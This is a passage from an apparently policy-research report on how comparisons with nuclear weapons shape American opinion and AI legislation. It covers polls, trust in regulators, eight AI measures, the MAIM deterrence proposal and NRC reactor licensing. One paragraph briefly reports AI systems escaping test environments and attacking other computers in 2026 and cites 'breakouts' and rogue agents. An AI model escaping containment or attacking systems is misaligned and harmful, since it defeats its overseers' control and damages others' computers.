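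Americans also favour AI nonproliferation when poll questions don't mention nuclear weapons. In the June questions published in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 71% put keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies ahead of giving developers freedom to innovate, and 17% put freedom first. Limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries were supported by 64% and opposed by 16%. Republicans backed those limits more than Democrats did, by 72% to 61%. Speakers who use the nuclear example to argue for export controls would therefore be defending a policy most Americans already support.

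### National or international control

Americans are less sure who should control advanced AI. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 for RAND, an American research organisation. When asked how important it was for someone responsible to monitor the most capable AI systems, 78% rated it at least 6 out of 10. Respondents were then asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, a multinational partnership, a partnership between government and business, private firms, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

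"None of the above" was the most common answer. Sargent and colleagues treat this answer as having no opinion, but some respondents may have trusted none of the listed bodies. Of those who chose a listed body, more than half chose either the multinational partnership or the government-business partnership. The US government and private firms had moderate support.

The multinational option differs somewhat from an IAEA for AI. Sargent and colleagues discuss an agency on the IAEA's model, which would keep a register of approved operators and inspect the places where companies train models, but their answer options did not mention it. They asked who should "manage and operate" AI systems, whereas the IAEA inspects reactors but doesn't run them. Someone could want international inspectors for AI without wanting an international body to operate it.

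Americans seem to support international cooperation alongside national rules but divide when they have to choose between the two. In the Maryland survey, 74% supported a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control, with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide the future of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, just ahead of national government agencies. But when Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act independently, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone, and independents split evenly.

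Opponents of an international agency usually object that it would limit what the United States can do, so voters are likely to weigh the proposal against that objection. One of the AI Policy Institute's June questions described a proposal for the United States and other countries to develop shared safety standards, "similar to international agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety". Voters then read an argument for the proposal and an argument against it, which was that China would carry on without restrictions. Overall, 55% supported the proposal and 26% opposed it. Among Republicans, 49% supported it and 33% opposed it.

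Most of the survey's proposals for domestic rules received more support than this. The nuclear comparison may have put some people off, or it may have won over some who would otherwise have objected to foreign influence. The mention of aviation and the warning about China may also have affected support, and the institute did not test a version without the nuclear comparison.

### Trust in governments and companies

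Some people want AI regulated but doubt that their government can do it well. The Pew Research Center report *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers surveys in 25 countries. In the median country, 55% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively. The share was 89% in India and 22% in Greece. Americans divided almost evenly, with 44% trusting their country to do so and 47% not. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people. In the United States, a few months into a Republican presidency, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their country to regulate AI effectively.

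People trusted the two leading AI powers less than the European Union. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Only 13% of Americans trusted China. An international agency would have to include both powers, as the IAEA does, and people might distrust it because of that. They might instead trust it more than either government, because each power would monitor the other. Poushter and colleagues did not ask about a UN agency, so their results don't show which is more likely.

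American trust in AI companies is lower still. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters by a progressive advocacy group, 12% trusted the companies to give enough priority to safety and 70% did not. In an earlier Pew survey, cited by the Future of Life Institute, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In most of Lundgren and Tallberg's seven countries, however, people trusted technology companies more than their government. The gap was especially large in India and South Africa, which may help explain why people there did not clearly prefer government rules to company rules.

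Much of Americans' support for government regulation of AI probably comes from distrust of companies. When the AI Policy Institute asked who should lead on safety standards, 62% chose the government and 24% chose companies, even though fewer than half of Americans trust the government to regulate AI effectively.

### Whether fear could reduce trust

A nuclear comparison that frightens people might make them trust regulators less, which could undermine a speaker who wants them to support one. Several surveys fit this idea. In 19 countries, Poushter and colleagues found that people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. The gap was widest in Greece, where 51% of the excited group and 16% of the concerned group had this trust. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier tended to have less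 trust in their government (a correlation of −0.26, where 0 is no relationship and −1 is a perfect inverse one) and in technology companies (−0.37).

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that, among 1,099 American adults in 2023, people who trusted government or AI companies more tended to perceive less risk from AI. Perceived risk had a correlation of −0.31 with trust in government and −0.39 with trust in AI companies.

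But these surveys can't show that fear reduces trust. People who already think their government is incompetent have good reason to expect AI to go badly, so distrust may cause the fear. General optimism could also produce both excitement about AI and trust in government. Only a survey experiment that asked about trust in particular regulators could tell these explanations apart.

Lower trust in government might not reduce the demand for rules much. Lundgren and Tallberg found almost no relationship between trust in government and agreement that AI needs regulation. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted government more were somewhat more likely to support both slowing AI development and banning some kinds of advanced AI, after controlling for trust in companies and in AI itself. Perhaps people need little trust in government to want some regulation, but more to want it to stop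 a company from building something.

Trust would matter more once a regulator was making decisions, because people who distrusted the regulator would have little reason to believe that a model it approved was safe. Comparing the regulator to an existing institution might increase trust if people trust that institution. None of these surveys asked how much people trust the IAEA or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

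### From fear to a preferred institution

Advocates who use a severity comparison often assume that it makes AI seem riskier, and that people who see more risk then want a stricter or more international regulator. Researchers have not tested the first assumption for nuclear comparisons, but the surveys contain evidence about the second.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who saw more risk in AI had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. Their preferences between government and company rules, and between national and international ones, differed much less from other people's. If seeing more risk caused the stronger preference for safety, comparing AI's dangers to those of nuclear weapons would make people want safer AI without making them much keener on an international agency, so a speaker who wanted an IAEA for AI would still have to argue for one.

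Sargent and colleagues found that people who thought monitoring AI was more important were more likely to choose the multinational partnership. Each extra point on the 10-point scale was associated with 23% higher odds of choosing it over "none of the above", and 12% higher odds of choosing the US government. People more concerned about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but not the multinational partnership. Comparing AI to the nuclear arms race could therefore lead people away from the institutions that comparing its dangers to those of nuclear weapons is supposed to promote. However, these findings are also correlations, and wanting AI monitored isn't quite the same as seeing it as dangerous.

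Perceived risk is much more strongly related to support for drastic policies than to support for regulation in general. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, perceived risk was the best predictor of support for slowing AI development and for bans. A one standard deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with a 0.49 standard deviation increase in support for slowing AI, after adjusting for trust and other traits. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, the correlation between perceived risk and agreement that AI needs regulation was only 0.11.

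Multiplying the two links gives a rough estimate of the whole chain. Suppose a nuclear comparison raised perceived risk by 0.1 standard deviations, about as far as the Pandora's box sentence seemed to move opinions of AI:

- Support for slowing AI: 0.1 × 0.49 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations
- Agreement that AI needs regulation: 0.1 × 0.11 ≈ 0.01 standard deviations

An experiment would need about 6,500 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the first effect, and about 130,000 to detect the second. The calculation assumes that each relationship is entirely causal, which probably overstates the effects. It also assumes that the comparison works only by raising perceived risk. If mentioning the IAEA makes inspectors seem like an obvious remedy, as Khong's account of analogies suggests, it could change which institution people prefer without raising perceived risk.

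### How much room is left

Public support for regulating AI is already high, which limits how much any message can raise it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 American adults that ended in March, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 83% among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 57% among those who expected it to be equally positive and negative, and 43% among those who expected it to be very positive.

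If a nuclear comparison moved ten people in every hundred from expecting an equal mix of good and bad from AI to expecting a very negative impact, and they took on the views of their new group, the share who thought the government had done too little would rise by only 2.6 points (10 × 0.26). A shift in outlook that large would be extraordinary for one message, yet a normal poll could not reliably detect its effect on support for regulation.

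In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, agreement that AI needs regulation averaged 5.28 out of 7 overall and 5.40 among Americans. People who saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk agreed slightly more than those who saw it as neither. Many enthusiasts evidently want regulation too, which partly explains why perceived risk predicts support for it so weakly.

Opinion on regulation also seems fairly stable. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated its question in June and July, the share who thought the government had done too little had risen to 68%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, so attitudes to AI can change quickly on subjects that affect people directly.

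Concern about AI has levelled off as well. In surveys by the Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. ChatGPT spread and the extinction statement appeared during those months. The share was 52% again in June 2026, after three years of nuclear comparisons from politicians and executives. Those comparisons may have had no lasting effect, or growing familiarity with useful AI may have offset their effect.

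Most people already agree that AI needs regulation, so there is more room to persuade them about who should regulate it. In the spring Annenberg survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% wanted the states to, but 33% were not sure. On the AI Policy Institute's question about international standards, 19% were unsure, and "none of the above" was the most popular answer in the RAND survey. An institutional comparison could influence many of these undecided people. To detect its effect, researchers should ask people to choose between particular regulators.

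## What proposals and laws have taken from the nuclear example

The nuclear comparison could shape policy without changing public opinion, by influencing the researchers, officials and lawmakers who write the proposals. Their articles, speeches and bills often use nuclear language, but far less often propose rules that only the nuclear example could explain.

### What researchers borrow

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for works in English that paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" or "atoms for peace", then checked reference lists for more. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear technology, strategy or history. She excluded works that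 discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing treaties and laws to particular uses of AI.

She sorted the works into four problem areas. Some study the early years of a powerful technology, especially the period from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first atomic test in 1945. Others cover security and strategy, such as arms races and deterrence. Work on international institutions and agreements often discusses the IAEA as a model. The most recent area is domestic safety regulation, where researchers study the Nuclear Regulatory Commission along with the regulators of aviation, medicines and finance.

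Only some of these authors are looking for an institution to copy. Hatz's main finding is that they also use nuclear history for purposes that don't require AI and nuclear technology to be very similar.

Some researchers borrow concepts from the nuclear example. Stafford and colleagues, for example, modelled competition in AI by combining the fears that drive a nuclear arms race with the rewards for finishing first in a patent race. In their model, spending more on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

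Other authors look to nuclear history for mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve America's lead, and that an AI agreement that locked in one country's advantage would look just as unfair to its rivals. The philosopher Toby Ord cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. He argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind, so developers can't safely leave research on controlling AI until just before they build a powerful system.

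Nuclear history can also make drastic proposals easier to discuss. Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive, including ending national control of the bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the idea of international control for new technologies such as AI, though they acknowledge how much sovereignty states would have to give up.

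Hatz offers these uses as a reply to critics, including Klyman and Piliero, who list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Those differences can also be instructive. If an IAEA for AI would fail because software is harder for inspectors to track than uranium, it is useful to know that before founding one.

Her review left out works that made no recommendations, which favoured authors who had found nuclear history useful. The 43 works are therefore not a measure of how common the comparison is in research on AI governance generally. She also did not trace what lawmakers did with the scholarship. Her impression is that nuclear models dominate proposals about catastrophe and international security, but she notes that the European Union's AI Act draws on product safety law.

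### The claim that the comparison misleads policy

Gibbons is much less favourable. She writes in her title that nuclear analogies are "steering AI policy off course" and examines three: the concentration of authority in one person, the comparison of nuclear safety with AI safety, and the framing of AI development as a Manhattan Project.

Gibbons acknowledges a limit to her own analogy between a president and the head of an AI company. A president's order could kill millions of people within half an hour, while the harm from releasing a model comes later, when other people misuse it on a large scale. She quotes two nuclear experts who say that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. A rule modelled on the launch decision would therefore cover the release itself but miss much of the danger that follows.

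Gibbons wants the US government to have the space and time to address the threats from advanced AI. She argues that the Manhattan Project framing works against this because a race leaves no time to spare. This part of her argument is the easiest to check against what governments have done.

She and Hatz can both be right, because a researcher who spends forty pages on why the Baruch Plan failed is using nuclear history differently from an official who wants a slogan. But Gibbons's title makes a causal claim, and nuclear rhetoric is not enough to prove it. If the comparison has influenced policy, some of its effects should be visible in the rules.

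### Eight measures compared

Nuclear regulation relies heavily on approval before operation, inspections, and control of the materials that a bomb or reactor needs. The table shows which of eight AI measures include these features, and which include three others that are common in many industries. For the EU AI Act, the table covers only the rules on general-purpose models. A dash means the feature is missing from the published summaries of a measure, though a long bill may still contain it.

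| Measure | Approval or power to block | Inspection | Control of inputs | Disclosure | Incident reports | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Commission can restrict sale | Commission can test models | – | Yes | Yes, for the most powerful models | – |
| California SB 53 (in force) | – | – | – | Published safety plan | Within 15 days | – |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | – | – | – | Published safety plan | Within 72 hours | – |
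| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | – | – | – | Published safety plan | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Yearly, independent, from 2028 |
| White House accord (voluntary) | – | – | – | – | – | Internal and independent |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Government can block a model | Independent verifiers | – | Yes (July version) | Yes (July version) | Yes (July version) |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Approval before release | Independent verifiers | – | – | – | – |
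| SAFE AI Act (draft bill) | Government can block a model | Government evaluators inside companies | Regulator can limit inputs | – | – | – |

The three state laws are similar because lawmakers copied from one another. Illinois modelled its law substantially on those of California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three now amount to a national standard in practice, since the developers of advanced models operate in all three states. None of these laws gives an official the power to stop a model's release. They rely on companies to write and publish a safety plan, to report serious incidents and, in Illinois, to pay an outside auditor.

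The EU AI Act is stricter. It regulates AI somewhat as the EU regulates machinery or medical devices, with heavier duties for riskier uses. Companies don't need approval to release a general-purpose model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to test such models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act uses compute to identify models powerful enough to face extra duties, but it doesn't limit how much compute a company may use.

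The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. Six companies promised to adopt internal controls, independent audits and protections against their systems gaining unintended access to other systems, and President Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

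The three federal proposals go much further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to nuclear licensing because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block models but would not set binding federal safety standards.

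The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced its outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Companies would be liable if their models' unintended actions harmed others. The regulator could also require them to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

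### Resemblance to nuclear rules

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators resemble the resident inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts at every commercial nuclear plant, but they also resemble the federal examiners who work inside the largest American banks. Schiff (2026) praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies in a September post, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and discussed it in connection with the companies' own calls for regulation. Lawmakers could have arrived at the idea without drawing on nuclear regulation.

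Most of the other features in the table also exist outside the nuclear industry. Aviation regulators collect incident reports, public companies pay for audits, and medicines need approval before sale. The most distinctively nuclear feature is the control of inputs, since few other industries account for their raw materials gram by gram. Among the eight measures, only the SAFE AI Act has anything like it, but its limits are meant to slow a company's progress, whereas nuclear safeguards are meant to detect whether someone has diverted material to a bomb. The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips, but under trade law rather than any of these measures.

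None of the eight would create an international inspectorate either, though that has been the most prominent institutional comparison since 2023. Putting domestic rules first fits LaRoche and Panda's argument that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

The closest thing to licensing in current American practice came from a government that rejects nuclear-style institutions for AI. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, and a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models followed. The review process is confidential and gives the government priority access to models. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of campaign groups asked Trump to publish the framework. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as,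 in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach.

The administration gave other reasons for the June order: cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure, and keeping the United States ahead in AI (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). Trump has also called fears about AI a "hoax". So a government can move towards reviewing models before release without accepting the comparison with nuclear weapons, whether about severity or about institutions.

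### Illinois

Illinois is a useful test because its governor, JB Pritzker, made one of the bluntest comparisons by any American official between the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons. In an interview that aired on 20 September 2026, he called AI "dangerous on the level of nuclear weapons" (ABC News, *Gov. Pritzker*, 2026). The remark alone might suggest that fear of a nuclear-scale disaster led to the state's AI law, SB 315.

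Pritzker made his nuclear remark eleven weeks after he signed SB 315, so the remark cannot have prompted the law. Both houses of the Illinois legislature had passed the bill almost unanimously in May, and he signed it on 6 July according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), or a day later according to Latham & Watkins. In his speech at the signing, quoted in CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*, he called AI "the single most significant technological innovation and development of the modern age" and talked about growth and productivity as well as risk.

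The law's one unusual feature, the yearly independent audit, also has an ordinary legislative history. Representative Daniel Didech, who helped lead SB 315, had already included third-party audits of large developers in an earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. A rival proposal from Senator Bill Cunningham, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected developers that published safety plans from liability for catastrophes they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. The legislature was choosing between kinds of disclosure and liability rules familiar from many industries.

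Supporters described the law in similar terms. A campaigner quoted in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* called its requirements a baseline that people already expect from "every other high-impact industry". Anthropic, which said it was the first AI lab to support the bill, praised its combination of transparency and independent verification.

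The law mentions nuclear weapons as something AI might help people make. Armentrout explains in *Pritzker assembling Illinois Artificial Intelligence Cabinet to assess possible AI threats* that its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The harm must include death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A single bus crash or apartment fire can come close to that, so the threshold is far below what "on the level of nuclear weapons" suggests. The penalties are also modest for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

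Pritzker made the comparison but did not ask for nuclear-style rules. In the same interview he rejected Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence and said there was no need to shut AI down entirely. Ten days later, Pritzker (2026) opened *March Us Toward the Summit, Not the Chasm* with President Johnson signing the NPT in 1968. He then asked Congress to start from the Illinois law, which requires disclosure and audits, and called for talks on AI with both allies and adversaries. The NPT is a natural precedent for the talks, since it came out of negotiations between enemies, but not for the audits, because it relies on inspectors from an international agency.

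Pritzker may yet want more, since he wrote that Illinois would "press further" if Washington failed to act. So far he has compared AI's danger to that of nuclear weapons but backed fairly ordinary regulation. In the surveys, too, how much risk people saw in AI had little to do with which kind of regulator they preferred.

### The Manhattan Project as a reason for speed

The race comparison appears more clearly in official policy. In its 2024 report to Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress set up to study the security effects of trade with China, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and for multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Chris Wright's "Manhattan Project 2" followed about three months later. His department later posted on social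 media that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN" (quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*).

In the November 2025 executive order that launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to use AI in scientific research, President Trump called for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. None of the eight measures in the table has such an explicit link to a nuclear precedent.

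Other policies point in the same direction without always using the name. The administration's AI Action Plan made winning the AI race a matter of national security, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. In February 2026, American officials promoted exports of American AI at the Delhi summit (The White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In May, the Department of War agreed with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks.

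This looks little like the original Manhattan Project. The US Army ran the wartime programme in secret, paid for it with public money and owned the factories. Today private companies raise most of the money, own the models and sell them to the public, while the government removes obstacles and buys their products. The name, the urgency and the aim of beating a rival have carried over. Companies that want fast permits and government contracts have good reason to like this version of the comparison.

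It also leaves out that American leaders rushed to build the bomb partly because they feared Germany was building one, when Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. His advisers expected it to take three or four years, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). Someone who applied this lesson to AI would first find out whether China was actually racing towards the same goal, and how fast.

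The comparison may have had little effect even here. Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI in 2019, long before anyone in his government spoke of a second Manhattan Project. The slogan may therefore have helped officials promote a policy they already wanted. It could still have mattered by making the policy seem more urgent or respectable, or by moving money towards the Department of Energy, which traces its origins to the wartime Manhattan Project.

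### A deterrence proposal

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took a different idea from the Cold War. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplied training data. The three opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI, arguing that rivals would try to stop one country from building a system that could dominate them.

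Their alternative, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), adapts mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. Under MAIM, each major power watches its rivals' AI projects and sabotages any that seems close to a decisive advantage, perhaps with a hidden cyberattack that spoils the training of a model, or in the extreme by bombing a data centre. Because every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. To keep the standoff stable, the three authors propose that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

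Besides MAIM, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes using AI to make the United States more competitive, and securing chips and model weights to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and hostile states.

Under mutual assured destruction, both sides already have the weapon, and each threatens to retaliate if attacked. MAIM borrows this logic, but the threat is to attack something a rival has not finished building. That makes it closer to Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor than to the standoff between Washington and Moscow. Preventive attacks are risky for the attacker too, because the target can strike back.

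The proposal therefore depends on whether a government could tell, in time, that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. With nuclear weapons, a country crosses a fairly clear line when it has a working bomb. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, the strategic value of AI grows continuously, so there may be no such line. A government that waited for clear proof might act too late, but acting on suspicion could start a war over an ordinary data centre. Defenders of the proposal can reply that sabotage short of war is already common, and that a vague threat may still make rivals more careful.

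Two proposals draw on nuclear deterrence theory but reach opposite conclusions about whether AI infrastructure should be protected from attack. Baum and colleagues, whose work is covered in Hatz's review, suggest threatening retaliation against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist. MAIM relies on keeping that infrastructure open to attack. None of the laws and bills in the table follows either proposal.

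### Why influence is hard to prove

People may use the nuclear comparison because it supports a policy they already favour. Someone who wants inspections can cite the IAEA, and someone who wants public money for data centres can cite the Manhattan Project. It is hard to tell from their speeches whether the comparison persuaded them or they already held that view.

It is hard to show that the nuclear analogy influenced even the American proposal most likely to have drawn on it. In May 2023 Sam Altman cited the IAEA to a Senate subcommittee and asked for a new agency to license the most powerful AI models. Four months later the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing regime for advanced AI. But Altman had recommended licensing directly, so the senators could have taken his advice without relying on the analogy. At the same hearing,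 the psychologist Gary Marcus had also suggested a different model, a safety review like the one for new medicines.

Speakers often cite nuclear energy alongside other regulated industries. In September 2026 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that frontier AI should need a licence, as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy do, according to Rinaldi's *Cosa possono insegnarci le armi nucleari sulla regolamentazione dell'IA* (2026). If a government followed his advice, nobody could tell which of the three examples had persuaded it.

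Alarming events can also lead people both to compare AI to nuclear weapons and to regulate it. In the summer of 2026, AI systems escaped from test environments and attacked other computers, and employees of AI companies spoke out about the dangers. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited these incidents when they asked the Senate for binding safety standards. Three days earlier, Schiff had cited rogue AI agents, the warnings of experts and Congress's failure to regulate social media in his post. Pritzker mentioned "breakouts" in the interview where he compared AI to nuclear weapons.

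The timing fits this explanation better than the nuclear one. The sponsors' July summary of the original FRONTIER Act listed model cards (public descriptions of a model), risk plans, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, the revised version included a power to block dangerous models, and there were also two stronger proposals. Nuclear comparisons had been common since 2023, so they can't easily explain why Congress became much bolder in those five months.

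One could reasonably reply that the incidents explain why Congress acted in 2026, while the nuclear example may help explain why approval and inspection seemed the obvious things to add. Khong's account of Vietnam suggests that officials can have an analogy in mind before a crisis makes them need it, and that it then shapes which responses they consider. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the years after Hiroshima as such a time, when people could discuss ideas that had seemed extreme.

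Companies also influence the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and blamed the company's commercial interests. After bargaining between companies, campaigners and both parties, a bill may keep nothing of the analogy that inspired its first draft.

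Comparing the histories of two technologies cannot remove these difficulties. Hatz notes that historians cannot observe what would have happened if a decision had gone the other way, and that nuclear weapons are a single case. The same applies to AI laws, since nobody can observe what they would look like in 2026 if AI had never been compared to nuclear weapons.

Internal government records could provide better evidence, as they did in Khong's study of Vietnam. For AI, the most useful documents would be successive dated drafts of a bill, staff memos explaining the changes, and notes of meetings with outside experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes one such meeting, held in February 2026, where specialists in AI and nuclear risk discussed which lessons of the nuclear age apply to AI. If a feature first appeared in a draft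 after a meeting like that, and staff cited the nuclear example as the reason in a memo, the case for influence would be strong.

The wording of bills is a quicker test. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the regulator must refuse a reactor licence that would be "inimical to the common defense and security". If an AI bill uses that phrase, its drafters probably worked from the nuclear statute. A researcher could compare the text of every AI bill with nuclear, medicines, aviation and banking law and count the shared phrases. Copied phrases would show where the details came from, though they would not prove that the nuclear example had changed anyone's mind about licensing.

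Researchers could fill some gaps by interviewing the people who wrote the bills soon, before they settle on a simplified account. They should ask staff which alternatives they considered and why they dropped them, because an analogy's main effect may be to keep some options from being considered. An official who thought of AI as a weapon, for example, might never have considered the liability rules that apply to ordinary products.

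Much of the written evidence will take years to appear. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and its committee records generally stay closed for 30 years in the House and 20 in the Senate. The public can start requesting presidential records five years after a president leaves office. State governments are often more open, so the first good evidence may come from places such as Illinois, California and New York.

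## Whether nuclear-style licensing suits AI

Lawmakers have put approval before release into bills such as the MONITOR Act, and whatever their reasons, the approach would have to work for AI. Reactor licensing relies on several facts about reactors, only some of which are also true of AI.

### How the NRC licenses a reactor

A company that wants to build a reactor starts by applying to the NRC. The main part of the application is a safety analysis report, which covers the design, the site, hypothetical accidents, and the equipment that would prevent or limit them. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, staff first check that the application contains enough information to review, then hold a public meeting near the site.

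The staff then compare the plans with the commission's regulations. They consider earthquakes, the number of people living nearby, how the plant should respond to accidents, emergency plans, and whether the company has the skill to run a reactor. An independent committee of experts also gives advice. It used to review every application, but a rule the NRC announced in November 2026 focuses it on new kinds of reactor and the issues that matter most for safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Before the NRC grants a construction permit, a board of one lawyer and two technical experts holds a public hearing.

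A company with a construction permit needs a separate operating licence to run the reactor. It applies for that licence once the design is final and submits another safety analysis. Almost every reactor now running in the United States went through these two steps. Since 1989 the NRC has also offered a combined licence, which covers construction and operation but lists the tests that the finished plant must pass. The NRC lets the plant start only after checking the results.

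The licence also limits how the company may run the plant and requires it to keep testing the equipment. Inspectors check that the company complies, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down. In March 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty.

The NRC does not always use this power promptly. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio so that inspectors could look for cracks, but the commission let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. According to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide by NRC staff (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), the NRC introduced a process for documenting such decisions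 after a government audit of the episode.

### One accident in 10,000 years

In 1986 the NRC set a goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of fatal cancer from all other causes (*Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk*). Nobody can measure such a small addition directly, so the NRC uses the frequency of core damage as a stand-in. Core damage means that the reactor's fuel has lost its cooling and overheated so badly that the radioactive material inside could harm the public if it escaped. The usual benchmark is no more than one such event per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

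People who want similar limits for AI sometimes misstate these figures. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) describes the cancer goal as requiring a reactor to have less than a 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks nearby. Probably no plant could pass that test, because every plant releases a little radiation. The core damage benchmark is also less strict than it sounds, since the NRC weighs it alongside safety margins, inspections and other evidence.

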